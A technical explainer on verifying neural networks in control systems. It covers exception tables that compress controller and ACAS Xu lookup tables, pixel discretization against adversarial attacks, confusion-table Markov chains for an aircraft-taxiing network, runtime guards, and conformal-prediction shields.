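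1. List the valid commands for each of the 100 squares. In 78 squares, both commands are valid. In the first nine squares of the top row, only "right" is valid. In the ten squares of the last column and the three squares beside the walls, only "up" is valid.
2. Train a classifier to choose a valid command from the square's centre. Suppose training produces the score 8.8 − x again.
3. Run the classifier on all 100 centres. It chooses a valid command in 97 squares but "right" in the three squares beside the walls.
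4. Store those three squares in an exception table with the command "up".

While driving, the robot rounds its position to a square and looks it up in the exception table. If the square is not there, the robot uses the network's command. The robot now reaches the door from any starting position in at most 19 moves. The network's 97% accuracy alone would not have guaranteed this, because a robot to the left of a wall would have driven into it.

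The memory saving is negligible at this size. The full table needs one bit per square, or 100 bits. Each exception needs 8 bits, 7 to identify the square and 1 for the command, and the network's two numbers take 32 bits each. The three exceptions and two numbers therefore take 24 + 64 = 88 bits. If the classifier were wrong in 13 squares, the exceptions alone would take 104 bits, more than the full table. Compression saves substantial memory when the table has millions of cells and the network is wrong in few of them.

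### Compressing controller tables

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, use this method for simulated cars and other machines. They start with a table that lists, for each cell of the state space, all the commands that keep a guarantee, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. The network labels each cell with a command rather than a position.

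The method uses classification rather than regression because the valid commands may not form a continuous range. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering by −3, −2, 2 or 3 units may be safe, while 0 leads to a crash. A regression network trained on all four values would tend towards their average, 0. The classifier gives each possible command a score, and training accepts any valid command as correct. The network can therefore choose similar commands in neighbouring cells, which makes the table easier to imitate.

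The table shows their results. The last column is an estimate, which assumes that the exceptions take up the same share of the original memory as they make up of the cells.

| System (state coordinates) | Cells with an invalid command | Original table | Network | Exceptions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (2) | 0.002% | 275 MB | 1.2 MB | 0.005 MB |
| Car (3) | 0.22% | 465 MB | 1.1 MB | 1.0 MB |
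| Car (4) | 3.63% | 2,240 MB | 1.4 MB | 81 MB |
| Car (5) | 0.45% | 47,100 MB | 1.5 MB | 212 MB |
| Pendulum (2) | 0.11% | 78 MB | 0.9 MB | 0.08 MB |

Majumdar and colleagues report that memory shrinks by a factor of 7,130 on average and up to 31,800, but their figures count only the network. Including the estimated exceptions reduces the factor from 31,800 to about 220 for the car with five coordinates, and from about 1,660 to 27 for the car with four. The savings are still large, and would be larger if only one valid command were stored per exception instead of all of them. Training and checking took between 6 minutes and 3.4 hours.

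The same paper also describes networks that take a cell and a command and predict the box of cells that the system can reach in one time step. One version uses regression to predict the box's centre and size, then enlarges every box by the largest errors found on any input so that no reachable cell is missing. The other version is a classifier that identifies the cells at two opposite corners of the box, with a separate output head for each coordinate, and stores its mistakes as exceptions.

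A single large error enlarges every box in the regression version but adds only one exception in the classifier. On average, the regression version therefore had 59% more transitions than the real system, compared with 3% for the classifier. But the regression networks were much smaller and needed no exception table. Extra transitions don't invalidate the resulting controller, but they may prevent the designer from finding one.

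*NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) does the reverse and turns a network into a table. It divides the state space into cells that are infinity-norm balls, runs a trained network at the centre of each, and searches for a controller among commands close to the network's outputs. The resulting controller uses one command throughout each cell. Searching only near the network's outputs made controller design more than 50 times faster for systems with many dimensions. The network doesn't need a certificate because only the table controls the system.

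### Exceptions in aircraft tables

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study networks with exception tables for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. The horizontal system has about 2.2 million grid points and the vertical one about 36.5 million. They train and test on every point because the network never has to handle an unseen point, so the aim is to memorize the table. In ordinary machine learning, testing on the training points would be a serious error.

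In the best configurations, the networks were right at at least 97% of the points. Even with the exceptions included, the horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical system by more than one order of magnitude. Classification again had an advantage. For the smaller vertical networks, training on only the best advisory cut the share of exceptions at least tenfold compared with training on the scores of all advisories.

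This guarantee holds only at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues contrast this design with an earlier one that divided part of the state space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove the network's advice correct throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the exception table, although the network may have been right there too. The earlier design covers readings between grid points, but the newer one covers them only if the aircraft's software first rounds each reading to a grid point.

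Such networks can have a serious weakness despite high average accuracy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the original 45 networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the table at 92% to 99% of the points where the table's output is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where the aircraft has to turn. An exception table corrects these mistakes but has to be large, and the paper puts the total at 65 MB or more for each of the five tables that make up the system.

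Boniol and colleagues use a *binary decision diagram* instead of a network. The diagram finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the cell's coordinates, and identical parts of the table share the same tests. This shrinks each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without any errors. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the advisories' scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders. Majumdar and colleagues object that decision diagrams still become too large for systems with many dimensions. But the diagram appears to be the better choice for a table as regular as that of ACAS Xu.

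An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the table, so agreement with the table doesn't guarantee safety. Boniol and colleagues checked ten safety properties proposed for the networks in *Reluplex* and found that four fail somewhere in the original tables. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which covered only selected networks.

### Rounding the pixels of an image

When the input is a camera picture, the system can round only the pixels. It can't round to the centre of the robot's square, because the network is supposed to find that square. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) replace each pixel with the nearest value from a short list of permitted values, called a *codebook*. This divides the brightness range into one cell per permitted value, but the network's labels are still objects such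 as digits.

Checking every possible rounded picture is hopeless, but a certificate for one picture needs only those that a small change can produce:

1. For each pixel, list the permitted values to which it could round after a change of up to r.
2. Form every combination of these values. Each combination is a possible rounded picture.
3. Run the network on all of them. If the label is always right, it is right for every change of up to r.

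Suppose the permitted values are 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 and r is 0.1. A pixel with brightness 0.3 can reach at most 0.4, so it always rounds to 0. A pixel at 0.45 can reach 0.55, so it may round to either value. Checking a picture with three such pixels takes 8 runs of the network, and checking one with 30 takes about a billion.

Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black or almost white, which suits this method. Chen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 digits and gave up on a digit if the number of combinations exceeded a limit. The limit was about a billion for the two smallest radii below and about 30 to 70 million for the others.

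| r | Certified | Too many combinations | Label wrong for some combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 0.43% | 2.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.30% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

The 96.43% at radius 0.1 beat the best earlier result, 94.18%, which came from a far more complicated method. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the best network in 2026 certifies nearly as many digits at three times that radius. Results collapse at larger radii because most pictures have too many combinations to check. At radius 0.3, a network with a two-value codebook and adversarial training still had about 97% accuracy under attack, but almost none of the pictures could be checked.

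The method failed on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Their colours form no well-separated groups, so a codebook with few colours loses too much detail, while one with many has colours so close that a small change switches one to another. With 2 colours, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 24.2%. With 300 colours, accuracy was 91.3% without an attack and 7.6% under attack, compared with 4.2% under attack without rounding. Chen and colleagues' count implies about 300^276 (10^684) possible rounded pictures for the median photograph. They concluded that rounding pixels is unlikely to make a fragile network robust except on very simple data.

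### Values near a threshold

Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, prove that no fixed codebook is safe for every picture. Suppose a digit of brightness 227 stands on a background of 127, on a scale from 0 to 255. A codebook of 0 and 255 has its threshold at 127.5, so the background becomes black and the digit white. If an attacker brightens half of the background pixels by one level, the change is invisible, but rounding now makes those pixels white instead of black, which is the largest change possible. Moving the threshold protects this picture but exposes another whose background lies next to the new threshold.

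An *adaptive codebook* depends on the picture. In the version that Feng and colleagues analyse, the threshold lies halfway between the darkest and the brightest pixel. For a picture with exactly two brightness levels that are w apart, it separates the two groups correctly after any change smaller than w/4. In the example, w is 100, so a change of 24 should be harmless:

1. The background pixels now lie between 103 and 151, and the digit's pixels between 203 and 251.
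2. The darkest pixel belongs to the background and the brightest to the digit, so the threshold lies between (103 + 203)/2 = 153 and (151 + 251)/2 = 201.
3. Every background pixel is below the threshold and every digit pixel is above it.

The system then makes the darker group black and the brighter group white, which produces exactly the same picture as before the attack. One run of the network is therefore enough to check every combination of changes of up to 24 levels.

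The proof depends on there being no pixel values between the two levels. In a photograph with smooth shading, some pixels lie close to any threshold, and an attacker can also shift the threshold by changing the darkest or brightest pixel. For real photographs, Feng and colleagues use more colours and blur the picture first. Under infinity-norm attacks, this raised accuracy on satellite images from 43.9% to 53.3% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (52.0% against 51.7%). These figures come from tests with attacks, so they are not certified guarantees.

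An adaptive threshold cannot remove the borders between the robot's squares either, because it works by comparing a picture's pixels with each other, and a single position reading has nothing to be compared with.

### When checking every case is feasible

Jia and Rinard's small network processed about 2.2 million inputs per second on one processor core. The table shows how long other checks would take at that speed. Networks for images are usually much slower.

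| Inputs to check | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the room | 100 | less than 0.1 ms |
| Grid of one ACAS Xu network | 860,672 | 0.4 s |
| One of the five original ACAS Xu tables | about 90 million | 40 s |
| One picture with 30 pixels near a threshold | about 1.1 billion | 8 min |
| Six coordinates with 100 values each | 10^12 | 5 days |
| Ten coordinates with 100 values each | 10^20 | 1.4 million years |
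| All black-and-white pictures of 1,024 pixels | about 10^308 | impossible |

Five days for six coordinates may be manageable despite the exponential growth in the number of cells, and many processors can share the work. The engineer also needs the right answer for each cell, and computing 10^12 right answers may take much longer than running the network on the cells. If the network were wrong on even a thousandth of the cells, the exception table would have a billion entries.

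For a network that receives pictures, bounding the output is usually the only realistic choice, because one bound can cover more pictures than any computer could list. For a network that receives a few measured quantities, designers should consider enumeration first, provided the application tolerates rounding. Jia and Rinard add that if some inputs are strongly related, a designer can round them together and leave out combinations that never occur, which may make enumeration feasible for a system with more inputs.

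## How to use a predicted cell in a control loop

A controller turns each label into an action, the action moves the robot, and the new position determines the next picture. To act safely, the controller needs either a set of cells that is guaranteed to contain the true state or a known probability that the label is right. Certified position estimators return such a set, so the controller can choose an action that is safe for every state in it. A known probability lets an engineer calculate how often the whole system will fail, but it doesn't guarantee that any single action is safe.

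### Ten steps in a corridor

Suppose the robot drives along a corridor with three lanes, and a network predicts its lane from a camera picture. The robot moves one lane to the right if the label is "left", moves one lane to the left if it is "right", and drives straight if it is "middle". An engineer tests the network on 1,000 pictures from each lane and counts the labels in a *confusion table*.

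| True lane | Labelled left | Labelled middle | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 950 | 40 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 960 | 20 |
| Right | 10 | 40 | 950 |

One wrong label in the middle lane does no damage by itself. If the network outputs "left" there, the robot moves to the right-hand lane, but if it outputs "left" again, the robot drives into the wall.

The table and the controller together form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The two outer lanes behave alike, so the chain is short:

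- From the middle lane, the robot stays there with probability 96% and moves to an outer lane with probability 4%.
- From an outer lane, it returns to the middle with probability 95%, stays where it is with probability 4% and hits the wall with probability 1%.

The robot starts in the middle, so it cannot crash on the first step. At each later step, it has about a 4% chance of being in an outer lane, which adds 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 to the chance of a crash. The chance of a crash over ten steps is therefore about 9 × 0.0004, or 0.36%. The chance of at least one wrong label is much higher, 1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5%, but the robot usually recovers. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a crash rises to about 33%.

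The calculation assumes that each picture is drawn independently. Suppose instead that the network is always correct except in 1% of runs, when glare makes it output "left" for every picture. A confusion table pooled over many runs shows only that 1% of the pictures from the middle and right-hand lanes are labelled "left". The Markov chain built from this table gives a crash probability of 0.09% over ten steps. The true probability is 1%, because every run with glare crashes into the wall after two steps.

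### The aircraft-taxiing study

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes how to build such a chain from a confusion table and a controller. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

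The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a colour picture. Its average errors are 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees. TaxiNet is a regression network, but the study rounds its outputs to five distance cells and three heading cells and so treats it as a cell classifier. The analysis has four steps:

1. Run the network on 11,108 pictures with known positions, and make one confusion table for distance and one for heading.
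2. Divide each count by the total of its row to get a probability.
3. Replace the camera and the network with these probabilities, and combine them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement.
4. Use a *model checker*, a program that analyses such chains automatically, to compute the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

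The size of the chain depends on the number of cells, not the size of the network, so the last step takes less than a tenth of a second. The tables show that when the aircraft was heading straight, the network predicted the correct heading cell for 4,748 of 7,035 pictures (67.5%). It predicted the cell for a turn to one side for 30.4% of the pictures and to the other side for 2.1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues present the failure probabilities as graphs. The numbers below come from solving their published chains for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight.

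| Failure | Control steps | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Turns too far | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Turns too far | 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |

These rates would be unacceptable in service, but the system was at an early stage, and Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact numbers.

Because the probabilities are estimated from a finite set of pictures, Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. This was so slow that in two hours they could not get past a time horizon of 4 in the model's count, or three control steps in the table. The intervals also leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never mistook one of the two turned headings for the opposite one in 2,101 pictures, but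 at 95% confidence the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14%.

### Guards that reject doubtful pictures

The guard in the table is a check that runs alongside the network and rejects pictures the network will probably misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues recorded the values of neurons in the last layers and used decision-tree learning to find patterns that go with large errors. A typical rule is that if one neuron is zero and another is positive, the estimate is probably wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees.

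Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. When a picture fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands control to the pilot. If failures were independent, five in a row would happen about once in 5,500 attempts. But a lasting cause such as darkness could make every picture fail, in which case handing over control is the right response. The results with the guard use new confusion tables built only from pictures that passed.

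These rules are patterns in data, so the network can still misread a picture that passes them. A margin certificate could serve as a guard instead. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu suggests using the network with a "reject" output by Leino and colleagues. The 2023 study could not use such a tool, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers and its training data were not available. Even with a certified guard, the engineer would have to measure how often the accepted labels are correct.

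### Wrong cells that do no harm

Păsăreanu also describes a worst-case analysis of the taxiing system, which assumes the network can output any cell at any time and determines which outputs can lead to failure. In one version, the network has nine labels, one for each combination of three distance cells and three heading cells, but the controller has only three commands.

If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to one side of the centre line and is turned more than 11.66 degrees towards the nearer edge, it has to turn back towards the centre line. The correct label triggers this command, but so do two wrong labels, one with the correct distance and a straight heading, and one with the correct heading and a central position. With any of the other six labels, the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

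A designer can train and certify the network against these three safe labels, as with the lists of acceptable labels for cells near a border. During operation nobody knows the true state, so a monitor can check only whether the analysis found the sequence of labels safe, and stop the aircraft if it didn't. This keeps the aircraft safe even if the network's labels are arbitrarily wrong, but the system is useless if the monitor stops the aircraft too often.

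*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea for continuous outputs. For a simulated lane-keeping car, the paper computes a set of network outputs, around the true value, that the controller can tolerate. The real network's output fell in this set more than 90% of the time in some conditions and much less often in others. The proof covers only the controller, since the evidence that the network's output stays in the set is statistical.

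### A separate table for each condition

A confusion table that combines day and night pictures may not describe the network's errors accurately in either condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the taxiing pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet named the correct heading cell for 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Among the dark pictures taken with the aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the network labelled 621 as turned to one side and only 499 as straight.

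They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line over 40 steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright for 40 steps | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
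| Dark for 40 steps | 55.1% |
| One pooled table | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure on a bright day and just over half the true figure on a dark night. It would be right only if the lighting changed at random from one step to the next.

An engineer often doesn't know in advance when the lighting will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a bound for any order of conditions. They look for limits on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions such that an aircraft starting a 20-step stretch within these limits also ends it within them, if it hasn't failed. If it fails with probability at most p in every such stretch, bright or dark, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most

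1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%, regardless of the order of light and dark. The bound covers only the conditions in the engineer's pictures, so it does not apply to fog if none of them show it. The analysis also treats the measured frequencies as exact, so its results have no confidence level.

### Intervals, and a check in the new environment

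In the corridor, 10 of the 1,000 pictures from the left lane had the label "right". A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the rate in both outer lanes can lie anywhere in this range, the chance of a crash over ten steps is between about 0.2% and 0.7%.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) puts such an interval on every entry of the confusion table, and the model checker then uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, a run is safe with at least a certain probability. The 95% accounts for the chance that the collected pictures are unrepresentative, and the probability of safety accounts for chance events during the run. In the printed algorithm, the 5% chance of error appears to apply to each cell separately,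 so covering all cells at once with 95% confidence would require wider intervals.

In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. From the starting corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 69.1%. This guarantee is cautious, since every run succeeded in four test sets of 1,000 simulated runs. The networks and sensors in this work output numbers, and the cells exist only in the analysis, but cell size strongly affects the guarantee. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability was 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide, 69.5% with cells 0.75 units wide, and 99.98% with cells 0.5 units wide. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 69.1%, which also came from cells 0.5 units wide, so the trend is more informative than the exact values.

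Peper and colleagues also test whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. The engineer collects new pictures there, again with known positions, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each misreading rate now is. The probability that the rates lie inside the old intervals measures how well the old model fits. Suppose that in a new corridor 30 of 1,000 pictures from the left lane are misread as "right". The plausible rates now centre on 3%, and the probability that the true rate lies inside the old interval of 0.5% to 1.8% is less than 1%, so the old guarantee should no longer be used.

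In the simulated test, this measure was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed, and zero in all ten environments with a biased sensor. These changes were easy to detect because the bias cut the success rate to about 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the old model still applied. They also report the median over all cells, so the network could fail completely in almost half of the cells without lowering the result. Using the worst cell would avoid this, but it requires enough new pictures in every cell.

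### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. An engineer measures the network's error on N new pictures and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 pictures and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than this bound is at least 95%.

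The argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, but it works for any network size and any distribution of errors. Errors on successive pictures from one drive are usually not exchangeable, because an error at one step makes a similar error at the next more likely. The simplest remedy is to require a stricter bound at each step. For a 95% guarantee over 90 steps, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.056%, and a finite bound then requires at least 1,799 recorded runs.

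Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by treating a whole run as one sample. They also let the bound vary over the state space, because a camera may be accurate in one place and poor in another. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into regions, and divide the permitted 5% among them.
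2. For each recorded run, note the largest error in each region.
3. Apply conformal prediction to these largest errors, which gives one error bound per region.
4. Compute every state the system can reach if the error in each region stays within its bound.

The probability that the true state stays inside the computed sets for the entire run is at least 95%. The regions are cells used in the proof, and the network outputs a number.

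Geng and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, using a network that estimates the car's position from pictures. With seven regions, the computed sets were 21% smaller in total than with the best time-varying bounds. But the computation took 256 hours, compared with 48, because the verifier has to follow separate branches whenever a set overlaps several regions. They blurred the calibration and test pictures in the same way, so the 95% guarantee doesn't cover blur that appears only after calibration.

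For a cell classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of labels that contains the true cell with a chosen probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses these sets in the taxiing system, where a *shield* blocks every command that would be unsafe in at least one cell of the set. If the set includes a cell where the aircraft is heading off the left edge and another where it is heading off the right edge, no command is safe in both, so the shield blocks every command and the system gets stuck.

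Longer drives need a higher confidence level for each set. If each set misses the true cell with probability 5%, the probability of at least one miss in ten steps can be as high as 50%. To keep that probability to at most 5%, each set needs a confidence of 99.5%, which makes the sets larger, so the shield blocks more commands. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields that use such sets at 95%, 99% and 99.5% confidence with a shield that receives a single label and uses intervals on the confusion probabilities.

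### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

| | Worst-case certificate | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Can any covered input cause an error above the bound? | How often will the system fail? |
| Assumption about inputs | Every input lies in the set that the proof covers | New inputs come from the same distribution as the test data |
| After a change in conditions | Still valid for covered inputs, with no guarantee for the rest | The stated probability may be wrong |
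| Longer operation | The bound stays the same | The chance of a failure grows |

A picture outside the covered set can be easy to detect, as with the stored boxes in the road-camera study. A change in distribution is harder to detect, because each picture may look normal while dangerous ones become more common. Deliberately altering the pictures also makes the measured frequencies meaningless, but a certificate with radius r still holds if no pixel changes by more than r.

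A worst-case proof doesn't account for how rare a mistake is. In the corridor, two wrong labels in a row can cause a crash, so the system fails a worst-case test even though the risk of a crash over ten steps is only 0.36%. If the network can't be made perfect, the engineer needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

An engineer can combine the two approaches by putting certificates into the confusion table. Suppose 870 of 1,000 test pictures from each lane have a correct label with a certified radius of at least r. The engineer counts these as correct under any noise up to r, and assumes that each of the other 130 gets the most dangerous label. The robot then moves from the middle lane to an outer lane with probability 13%, and from an outer lane it hits the wall with probability 13%. This gives a crash probability of 13% over ten steps, which is far above 0.36% but holds for any noise up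 to r, even if someone chooses the noise for each picture to cause a crash. The result still depends on the pictures being independent and similar to the test pictures before noise is added, and on the measured 87% being accurate.
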